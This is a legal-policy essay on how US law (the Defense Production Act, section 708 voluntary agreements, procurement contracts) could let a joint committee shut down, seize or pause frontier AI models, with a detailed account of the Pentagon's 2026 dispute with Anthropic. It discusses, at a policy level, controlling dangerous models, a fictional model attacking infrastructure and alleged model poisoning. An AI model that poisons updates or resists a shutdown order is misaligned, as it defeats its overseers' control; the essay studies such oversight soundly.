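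A 6–4 committee vote is not itself a DPA order. A lab that cut off its customers because of the vote alone would be taking a risk, even though the 1976 decision would support it. The lab would be much safer if a Commerce official signed an order with the same content. A lab that already wanted to withdraw a model might therefore ask the government to compel it.

### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted his terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department prohibited the military from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January, Hegseth had given the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use."

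Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, assumed that Hegseth meant Title I. He argued that the threat's legality depended on whether the government wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits or wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions.

#### The same model on new terms

If Hegseth wanted only to remove the contractual limits, the government could argue that it was ordering an existing product, because the model's weights and abilities would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. The allocation power explicitly lets the President set conditions.

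Anthropic could argue that its limits are part of the service and that it sells no version of Claude without them. It could also rely on Commerce's rule that a supplier may refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, at least until Commerce directed otherwise.

Rozenshtein cites Bullock's view that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", but he thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably gives the government the stronger case. That may put too much weight on the statute's wording. Commerce's policy is to use allocation only for supply problems that rated orders can't solve, and Claude was not in short supply. The Pentagon already had access to it and objected to the terms.

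#### A differently trained model

Forced retraining would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government's best argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have also taken the view that the Act lets the government require companies to accept contracts for things they don't normally produce.

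Baker replies that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. Courts have also become skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one attempt because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, while the DPA expressly allows compulsion.

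Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices, so forced retraining would violate its freedom of speech. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic choices about content are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Nobody knows yet whether it covers training an AI model.

The line between the two demands is less clear than Rozenshtein's analysis suggests. Since June 2025, Anthropic has offered versions of Claude built for national security customers, which refuse less often when handling classified material. The government could argue that adapting Claude to military needs is a service Anthropic already performs. Anthropic would then have to show that removing its two firmest limits is a different kind of work.

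Hegseth didn't have to win any of these arguments, because the threat alone might have made Anthropic give in. Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the department's terms for unclassified work. The department eventually designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein found this hard to reconcile with a claim that the military needed Claude badly enough to compel access.

### Order A: a power to produce, used to stop

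Title I is mainly a way to get things made and delivered, but under order A the lab would deliver nothing. Officials could try to use a rated order indirectly by buying so much of the lab's computing time that none remained for the dangerous model. But Commerce's rules forbid rated orders for more than the government needs, and the government would have to pay for all that computing time and find a use for it.

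Allocation fits better because, under Commerce's rules, an allocation directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or forbid it from using certain facilities for a given purpose. On its face, that would let an official order OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4 in its data centers.

There is a precedent from the Second World War. In 1942 the War Production Board closed gold mines it considered nonessential so that their miners and equipment could be used to mine more useful metals. The allocation statute of the time was worded much like the DPA. The mine owners later sued for compensation, and the Supreme Court rejected their claim in 1958.

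The gold mines were using workers and machines that the war effort needed elsewhere. Shutting down a dangerous model might free some computing power, but that wouldn't be the reason for shutting it down. The Supreme Court touched on this difference in *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), when it upheld an order that cut off a fuel dealer who had broken the rationing rules. The dealer wasted scarce oil, so cutting him off was part of distributing it efficiently. The Court added that the case would be quite different if officials had cut him off for reasons unrelated to distribution.

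The government could argue that order A protects critical infrastructure, which falls within the Act's definition of national defense. That would be plausible if the model had attacked power companies or hospitals. But a valid purpose doesn't turn a safety shutdown into an allocation of scarce supplies. The legal case for order A would be much stronger if officials needed the computing power for defense work and used it for that. If the machines sat idle, a judge would probably suspect that the claim of scarcity was a pretext.

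### Order B: access, weights and seizure

Order B covers two quite different demands. One is for access to a model that the lab already sells. This is an ordinary subject for a rated order, and the lab probably could not refuse the order unless it objected to the terms.

Most frontier labs sell answers from their best models but keep the weights, so a lab ordered to hand over its weights could argue that it doesn't supply them. If the model is unreleased, the lab could add that it made the weights only for its own use. Its position would be weaker if it had already installed copies of the weights in another company's data centers or on classified government networks, because the government could then argue that the lab does supply them.

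Officials might try to use section 705 instead, arguing that model weights are information. That reading seems strained, because the section is meant to help the government learn about a company so that it can administer the Act, and a copy of the weights would give the government the company's main product without paying for it.

Title II of the original Act, "Authority to Requisition and Condemn", gave the President a more direct power. It was one of the two seizure statutes that Truman's lawyers admitted they had not followed in the steel case. Congress let it expire in 1953 and repealed it in 2009, according to the U.S. Code's *Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). The repeal removed a provision that had lapsed decades earlier, so it is little evidence of what Congress thinks about seizing AI models. But the government can no longer claim that the DPA authorizes a seizure.

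The other seizure statute from the steel case, the Selective Service Act, is still in force. It lets the President order "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses. To use it for order B, the government would have to persuade a court that weights are an article and that a data center is a plant that produces them. It would also need to show that Congress had authorized the purchase.

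### Order C: allocating a rival's computing power

The best-supported way to carry out order C would be for the Defense Department to put a priority rating on its contract with OpenBrain. OpenBrain would then have to pass the rating on to its suppliers, and a cloud company would have to serve OpenBrain before a rival that had booked the same machines. The rival could lose its training run without receiving any document from the government, and section 707 would protect the cloud company if the rival sued it.

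OpenBrain may use the priority rating only for what it needs to fill the government's order, not for its commercial products. It needs special permission to use the rating to buy production equipment, which may include chips. A rival that owns its data centers would keep them.

Officials would need the allocation power to reach those data centers. The Act allows the President to allocate facilities, which include buildings and the services connected with their use. In a real shortage, he could plausibly order several companies to reserve a share of their computing power for defense. Order C would instead close down one company's training. Commerce's rules weigh against that because under them officials should spread the burden fairly and not make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

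The ten-seat committee's vote could make this problem worse. If five executives of one company cast most of the votes against a competitor, the competitor would cite that as evidence that the order had little to do with distributing scarce supplies.

Section 102 of the Act also bans hoarding. Once the President designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than their business reasonably requires, under the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*. The ban might cover chips that a company had left in a warehouse to keep them from competitors, but it would hardly cover chips that are training a model.

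In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies also have to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Making a company sell machines it owns and uses looks much more like the requisition power Congress let expire in 1953.

### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA has an end date, and Congress has repeatedly moved it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950. It has also let them lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The recent changes have been unusually short:

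| Date | Event | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Powers lapse | None |
| November 12, 2025 | President signs a stopgap spending law | January 30, 2026 |
| December 18, 2025 | President signs the annual defense authorization act | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2, 2026 | President signs another stopgap, H.R. 6500 | December 11, 2026 |

The latest extension is in section 2004 of H.R. 6500. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the bill as the House took it up on September 1, and the President signed it the next day (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The compulsory powers therefore expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them again.

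After a lapse, contracts that the government made under the Act remain in force, and the government can still sue or prosecute over earlier violations. The section 707 shield and section 708, which covers voluntary agreements among companies, do not expire. It is less clear whether a company must keep putting an unfinished rated order ahead of other work. The government can use the Selective Service Act instead for military goods, but that Act covers "articles or materials", which may not include an online AI service.

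An order to stop would be more vulnerable to a lapse in the Act than a contract to deliver. If Commerce had used its allocation power to shut down a model, the lab could argue that it was free to restart as soon as that power lapsed. A similar dispute could arise over information, because section 705 gives the President powers of inquiry for two years after the Act ends but is itself one of the sections that expire.

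H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the expiring powers until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on April 15, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing a demand for information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also create a subcommittee of officials to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defense.

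The bill's most important change for a joint committee would be to Title I, which the President could use only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also keep the existing conditions. Under such a law, Hegseth could not have relied on Title I against Anthropic unless the President had first declared an emergency that the order would address. That requirement would be a real obstacle in a dispute over contract terms, but a much smaller one after an AI system had attacked a hospital or a power grid, because presidents can declare national emergencies without asking Congress.

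## Industry agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets officials and competing companies draw up joint plans for national defense. It also gives the companies a defense if someone later sues them under antitrust law. It may come closer in form to a joint committee than any other statute now in force. Participation is voluntary, and the section stays in force even if the Act's compulsory powers expire. The antitrust defense is its main attraction for frontier labs, because merely agreeing with one another to slow down could otherwise break the law.

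### Why labs can't simply agree to pause

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the companies' reasons, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

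The antitrust risk depends on how a scheme is designed. Felstead examines one by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and other labs stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal pact but works much the same way. A formal pact carries the most risk. The terms that would make it credible, such as verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had made an agreement.

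A safety motive might not make such agreements lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic about AI agreements. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law already protects such agreements as "ancillary restraints", meaning restrictions that serve a legitimate joint project. That argument would probably work better for a joint testing program that delays a release than for a bare promise to stop training.

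Companies that lose an antitrust suit can owe plaintiffs three times their damages. State attorneys general can also sue when federal officials choose not to. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports their claim that the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

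### The labs' requests, and the replies

That month, Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He also had in mind coordination beyond conversations. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists possible limits on the computing power used for training, on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

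Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law had enough room for safety cooperation and offered to meet with any concerned lab. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the same division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also disagreed with Anthropic, and saw no need for a waiver for the two companies and Google to talk about safety.

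The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about a harder case, in which competitors agree to slow the rollout of new capabilities. Most still opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, doubted that the agencies could legally weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

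The replies are convincing about sharing research and warnings, but much less so about a promise to stop training. Woodward alluded to the two agencies' 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, but it covers technical information such as the signatures of known threats. Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies could issue new guidance, but it would not bind states or private plaintiffs, whereas a section 708 defense works against both.

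### How an agreement takes effect

Under the U.S. Code, the President must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". He can then consult companies and other interested groups about an agreement, or delegate this to a Senate-confirmed official, known as the sponsor. Under a 2012 executive order, the heads of several departments, including Commerce and Defense, already have this power. A sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and must first get the Attorney General's approval.

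The sponsor or a delegate chairs the meetings where the companies draft the agreement. The Attorney General and the FTC chairman attend or send delegates. The government must announce each meeting at least seven days ahead, and the public may attend unless there are legal grounds for closing it, such as classified information or trade secrets. The chair sends a word-for-word transcript to the Attorney General and the FTC.

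Two officials must then approve the agreement. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary for its defense purpose and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must consult the FTC chairman, who cannot block the agreement, and then find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Attorney General must also publish that finding. The companies can later adopt "plans of action" containing the practical details, but each plan needs the same two approvals.

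A federal employee must attend the meetings held to carry out the agreement. The companies keep minutes and other records, which the sponsor, the Justice Department and the FTC can inspect. The agreement lasts five years, and officials can renew it. The Attorney General or the sponsor can change or end it at any time after consulting the other agencies.

The antitrust defense covers civil and criminal cases under federal law and similar state laws. It doesn't stop anyone from suing. A company using the defense has to prove that it followed the rules, that its action fell within the agreement, and that the government authorized and actively supervised the arrangement. The defense fails if the opposing party shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

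Section 708 also provides a defense to breach of contract claims. A lab that canceled a cloud contract because of a pause could use this defense if carrying out the agreement "during an emergency" was the main cause of the breach. The lab would still have to limit the cloud company's losses as far as possible. The section doesn't define an emergency, so a precautionary pause might not qualify.

The exemption from FACA covers the initial consultations and any activity under an approved agreement that complies with section 708. A committee that carries out such an agreement could therefore include company representatives as voting members without needing a FACA charter. The sponsor can also set up separate advisory committees, but those are generally subject to FACA.

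Section 708 has its own openness rules, so the exemption doesn't provide secrecy for order D. Officials may close a meeting, but they must publish its time, place and nature within ten days. They must make transcripts and records available to the public, except protected material such as classified information and trade secrets. If officials improperly withhold transcripts or records, a federal court in Washington can order their release.

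### The pandemic and sealift agreements

FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) brought together companies that made and distributed medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. President Trump had delegated the necessary power to the Secretary of Homeland Security on March 27, 2020, and the Secretary passed it to FEMA's administrator. FEMA consulted the Attorney General and the FTC, considered public comments and published the agreement on August 17, almost five months after Trump's delegation.

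The practical work took place under plans of action. The first, which FEMA (2020) published in December, covered protective equipment and set up several subcommittees. FEMA (2021) added four more plans in May, including one for diagnostic tests. Companies could discuss shortages and distribution with officials and with one another, which would normally raise antitrust concerns. In September 2021, FEMA used the rule on closed meetings to announce two meetings about a week after holding them.

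The Maritime Administration (MARAD) first approved the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement in January 1997. The current version runs until October 1, 2029, according to MARAD's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement; Extension and Modification* (2024). Shipping companies agree in peacetime to make ships, space on ships and port services available to the military in an emergency. A Joint Planning Advisory Group of officials and carriers works out how to meet military needs, and the Defense Department can then call on capacity in three stages. The department has apparently never had to activate any of these stages.

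The sealift agreement also addresses a worry that labs would recognize, which is that a carrier that gives its ships to the military could lose commercial customers to its rivals. MARAD therefore lets participants make agreements with one another to serve both military and commercial customers during an activation, so each can protect its market share. Companies also have a financial reason to join, since enrollment gives them priority for the Defense Department's peacetime cargo, as FreightWaves' *VISA 'open season' in full swing* explains. MarineLink's *MARAD Extends Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement* reports that the agreement covered more than 90% of the US-flag vessels the military could use for supplies when MARAD extended it in 2014.

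### Drafting a pause

Suppose five labs want to pause any training run that could produce a model able to break into power grids without human help. The Secretary of Commerce could sponsor an agreement, with the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy taking part. The main terms might look like this:

| Subject | Possible term | Relevant rule in section 708 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect power grids and other critical infrastructure from AI agents that labs can't control | The agreement must help provide for the national defense |
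| Covered runs | Runs above a set amount of computing power, on models with a set level of hacking ability | The defense covers only actions within the agreement's scope |
| Trigger | A model fails a test run by an independent evaluator | The government must actively supervise the agreement |
| Committee | Five officials and one representative from each lab | Participants must be reasonably representative of the industry |
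| Verification | Evaluators check computing logs; labs don't exchange prices or customer lists | Companies must keep records and let officials inspect them |
| Length | 90 days, unless the committee votes to extend the pause | The Attorney General or the sponsor can end the agreement at any time |

Like the earlier example, this committee has ten seats, but each company representative comes from a different lab. A committee with only one company would probably fail the representativeness rule, and a company that pauses alone has little need for an antitrust defense. The same rule could require the sponsor to include smaller labs. That would partly address the objection of Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, to a small group of companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

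Section 708 neither requires nor forbids a vote, so the committee could decide 6–4 that a model had failed its test and that every participant must pause. But if the majority were all five labs and one official, a plaintiff would argue that the government was no longer supervising the companies. Requiring the sponsor's signature for every pause would be safer.

The labs would need to negotiate the agreement before a crisis. If they started after a model failed its test and took as long as FEMA did, the model could be obsolete before the agreement took effect. The President can waive the ten-day consultation if an event has damaged critical infrastructure, but the Attorney General must still approve the agreement. The sealift agreement is therefore the better template, because carriers settle the terms years ahead and the government only has to activate them.

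### Fitting a pause to the statute

Both precedents were meant to get more supplies or ships to where the government needed them. A pause would have companies produce less, which would have been a serious problem before 2009 because section 708 then tied agreements to preparedness programs and the expansion of production and supply. In 2009, Congress replaced that language with "national defense", which the Act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

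A pause on models that can attack power grids fits that definition reasonably well, but one meant to give society time to adapt to job losses would not. A pause to stop AI systems from designing their own successors falls somewhere in between, and the labs would have to explain how such work threatened national defense in particular.

The requirement that no less anticompetitive alternative exists could be harder to meet. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and doing so requires no agreement to limit output. A critic could argue that the labs should try this first. The Attorney General would then need evidence that inspections alone wouldn't work, perhaps because each lab would keep training for fear that the others would.

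The process also depends on an administration that has shown little interest in a slowdown. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and his Attorney General would have to approve the agreement. Ferguson couldn't block the agreement, but the sponsor would have to consult him.

### Companies that leave or never join

Even an approved pause would not carry out order C, because section 708 gives participants no power over a company that hasn't signed. Participants might try to close this gap by recruiting cloud companies that agree not to rent computing power to outsiders. That would look like a boycott, and the Attorney General would struggle to find that no milder arrangement would work. Foreign labs could also continue the paused work, and the defense would not protect participants from competition authorities abroad.

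Participants can also leave, since nothing in section 708 requires a company to stay or lets the government punish it for resuming a training run. The sealift agreement reduces this problem because carriers also sign contracts with the Defense Department, and their enrollment helps them win cargo. A paused lab would get a legal defense for coordinating with competitors, but it would not need that defense for its future conduct if it left and resumed training on its own. To keep the lab in the agreement, the government would have to offer something else, such as contracts the lab could lose by leaving.

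## Procurement contracts and exclusion from government business

A contract is the simplest way to give a joint committee power over a company that is willing to accept it. A frontier lab that wants money, computing power or help protecting its weights from foreign spies could promise in return to carry out the committee's decisions on a defined list of subjects. The government has wide freedom to make such a bargain. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court compared the government to a private buyer, who can choose suppliers and set the terms of purchase.

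A lab can refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic did in early 2026. The Pentagon responded by trying to exclude the company from government business, and the two federal courts that reviewed its actions reached opposite results.

### Two kinds of agreement

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which sets rules on competition, pricing, audits and standard clauses. Under a 1977 statute, agencies use procurement contracts when the main purpose is to acquire goods or services for the government's own benefit or use. An agreement to test models for the Pentagon fits that description, but one that mainly controls what a lab sells to the public doesn't, because the government would be paying the lab to limit its sales. Lawyers would probably get around this by adding the committee to a contract for a genuine purchase.

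"Other transactions", the kind of agreement behind the committee in *AI 2027*, are exempt from most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Congress gave NASA the power to make these agreements in 1958 and extended it to the Pentagon's research agency in 1989. The Pentagon can now use them for research and prototypes. It can also award follow-on production work without a new competition if it awarded the original project competitively and the prototype succeeded. The two sides can negotiate almost every clause, including how they settle disputes and how either can withdraw.

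A prototype project must be directly relevant to the effectiveness of military personnel or their systems. Officials could argue that this covers the security of any model the military uses, but they would find it harder to justify giving a committee control over the lab's consumer chatbot.

The government's legal authority is weaker when it uses its purchasing power to impose one rule on every contractor. In 2021, President Biden required federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against the coronavirus. Several appeals courts blocked the requirement because they doubted that a statute about efficient purchasing allowed a public health measure. A clause that the government negotiates with one lab is therefore legally safer than an executive order that makes every lab with a federal contract accept a committee.

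### What a lab could promise

For the ten-seat example, the contract might require the lab to:

- give government evaluators each new model at least 30 days before release
- keep any model above a set capability from customers, and from most of its own staff, until the committee has voted
- store the weights in a facility that opens only with two keys, one of which the government holds
- shut down a named model within 24 hours of a vote to do so

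These promises would cover orders A and B. Order C would be covered only if the rival had signed a similar contract, and few companies would let a competitor's executives vote on their training runs.

Even the shutdown promise would work only for copies the lab controls. The record in the Anthropic litigation shows that once Claude runs on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't access, change or turn it off. If the committee voted for order A, the lab could stop the copies it controls, but the Pentagon would have to stop the rest.

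If the lab ignored a committee vote, the government could withhold payment, end the contract for default and charge the lab for the extra cost of buying elsewhere. The contract could also fix damages in advance, but courts enforce these only if they reasonably estimate the loss, and nobody has a good way to estimate the loss from running a dangerous model for an extra week. Officials could ask a judge to order the lab to honor the contract, but judges do this only when money would not be enough. The government could probably show that in an emergency, but it would have to go to court first.

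The two-key facility would work much faster, because officials could refuse to use their key and the lab would then have to go to court. Officials have similar leverage if the model runs in a government data center. They can cut off its computing power without first proving a breach, although the lab might later claim damages.

### Can the government bind itself to the vote?

Suppose all five executives and one official vote to make the military stop using a model it relies on. Under an ordinary federal contract, the Pentagon could respond by ending the contract "for convenience", that is, whenever doing so serves the government's interest. Courts have read this right into contracts that left it out. The company recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. It has no equivalent right to end the contract, and it can challenge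 the termination only by showing bad faith or an abuse of discretion, both of which are hard to prove.

An other transaction could contain better terms for the lab, such as a large payment if the government ends the agreement. But officials generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so they couldn't promise to fund whatever the committee decides.

Congress also keeps its power to change the law. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favorable accounting treatment to healthy savings institutions that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished that treatment. The Supreme Court held the government liable for damages, but the new law stood. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears most contract claims against the United States, can award money but generally can't make an agency do what it promised. A well-drafted contract could therefore make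 the government liable for damages if it ignored the committee's vote, but couldn't force officials to follow it.

### Anthropic's two refusals

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a much smaller limit on the department's freedom. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. That July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic described it at the time as an other transaction agreement for prototypes.

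Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

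Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had offered at a December meeting to consider exceptions to its usage limits if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and counted it as part of the security risk. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. Even so, the episode suggests that the Pentagon would object to a joint committee where executives could outvote officials on military use.

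### From ultimatum to exclusion

At the February meeting where Hegseth threatened to use the DPA, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it didn't accept his terms by 5 p.m. on February 27. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies soon began cutting off access to Claude.

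Michael completed a four-page risk memo afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers a wider range of information technology. Challenges under the second statute must go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

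The early rulings differed. On March 26, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in the California case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported that she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war.

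### The two rulings

| | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Disputed words | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did Hegseth properly rule out milder measures? | No | Yes |
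| Did Anthropic have a right to be heard first? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |
| Did the government retaliate against speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside, permanent injunction | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

#### California: a supplier that argues is not a saboteur

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto" and therefore met this definition. Judge Lin disagreed, reading the words as covering secret acts such as hacking or planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its position openly for months.

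By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could tamper with an update if they wanted to. In her view, Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

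She also found procedural failures. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he had considered, but he stated the conclusion without discussing any. The Pentagon's rules also called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

On the First Amendment, Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk rose when the company became hostile "through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and that it had also denied the company due process by giving it no chance to respond before acting.

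Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that the President had exceeded his powers by telling agencies to stop using its products. She found that the company had not shown he clearly lacked the constitutional authority to do so. She also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. In a future dispute, a President who had quietly told agencies to buy from someone else, for ordinary reasons, would be in a much stronger legal position than Trump was.

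Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had supported the Pentagon in the Washington case, thought Lin had understated the military's problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product. That is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allows, but it doesn't explain why the supplier should also lose its customers at other agencies.

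#### Washington: what the company does, not why

Section 4713 does not mention an adversary and covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review. He took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, without implying bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion's central point, that the statute is about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

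Judge Henderson dissented on the statute's meaning, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts, and so should cover only similarly deceptive or subversive conduct. In her view, the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce limits the Pentagon disliked would certainly count as a risk.

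Henderson seems to have the better reading. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of those models involve manipulation under the majority's definition. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asks whether a cloud provider would also qualify if it threatened to cut off a customer that didn't pay. The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the D.C. Circuit deferred to Hegseth on both points, accepting that he could prefer a "clean break" to the cost and delay of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

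#### Where the courts really conflict

The statutory rulings are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive under the narrower law. The courts also focused on somewhat different restrictions. Lin described contractual limits that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, while the D.C. Circuit emphasized refusals that result from training.

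The two courts' constitutional conclusions are much harder to reconcile. Both knew that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements. Lin thought this showed that officials were ready to make a deal and had punished the company for speaking out. The D.C. Circuit thought it showed that the failed negotiations, rather than the company's speech, had caused the exclusion.

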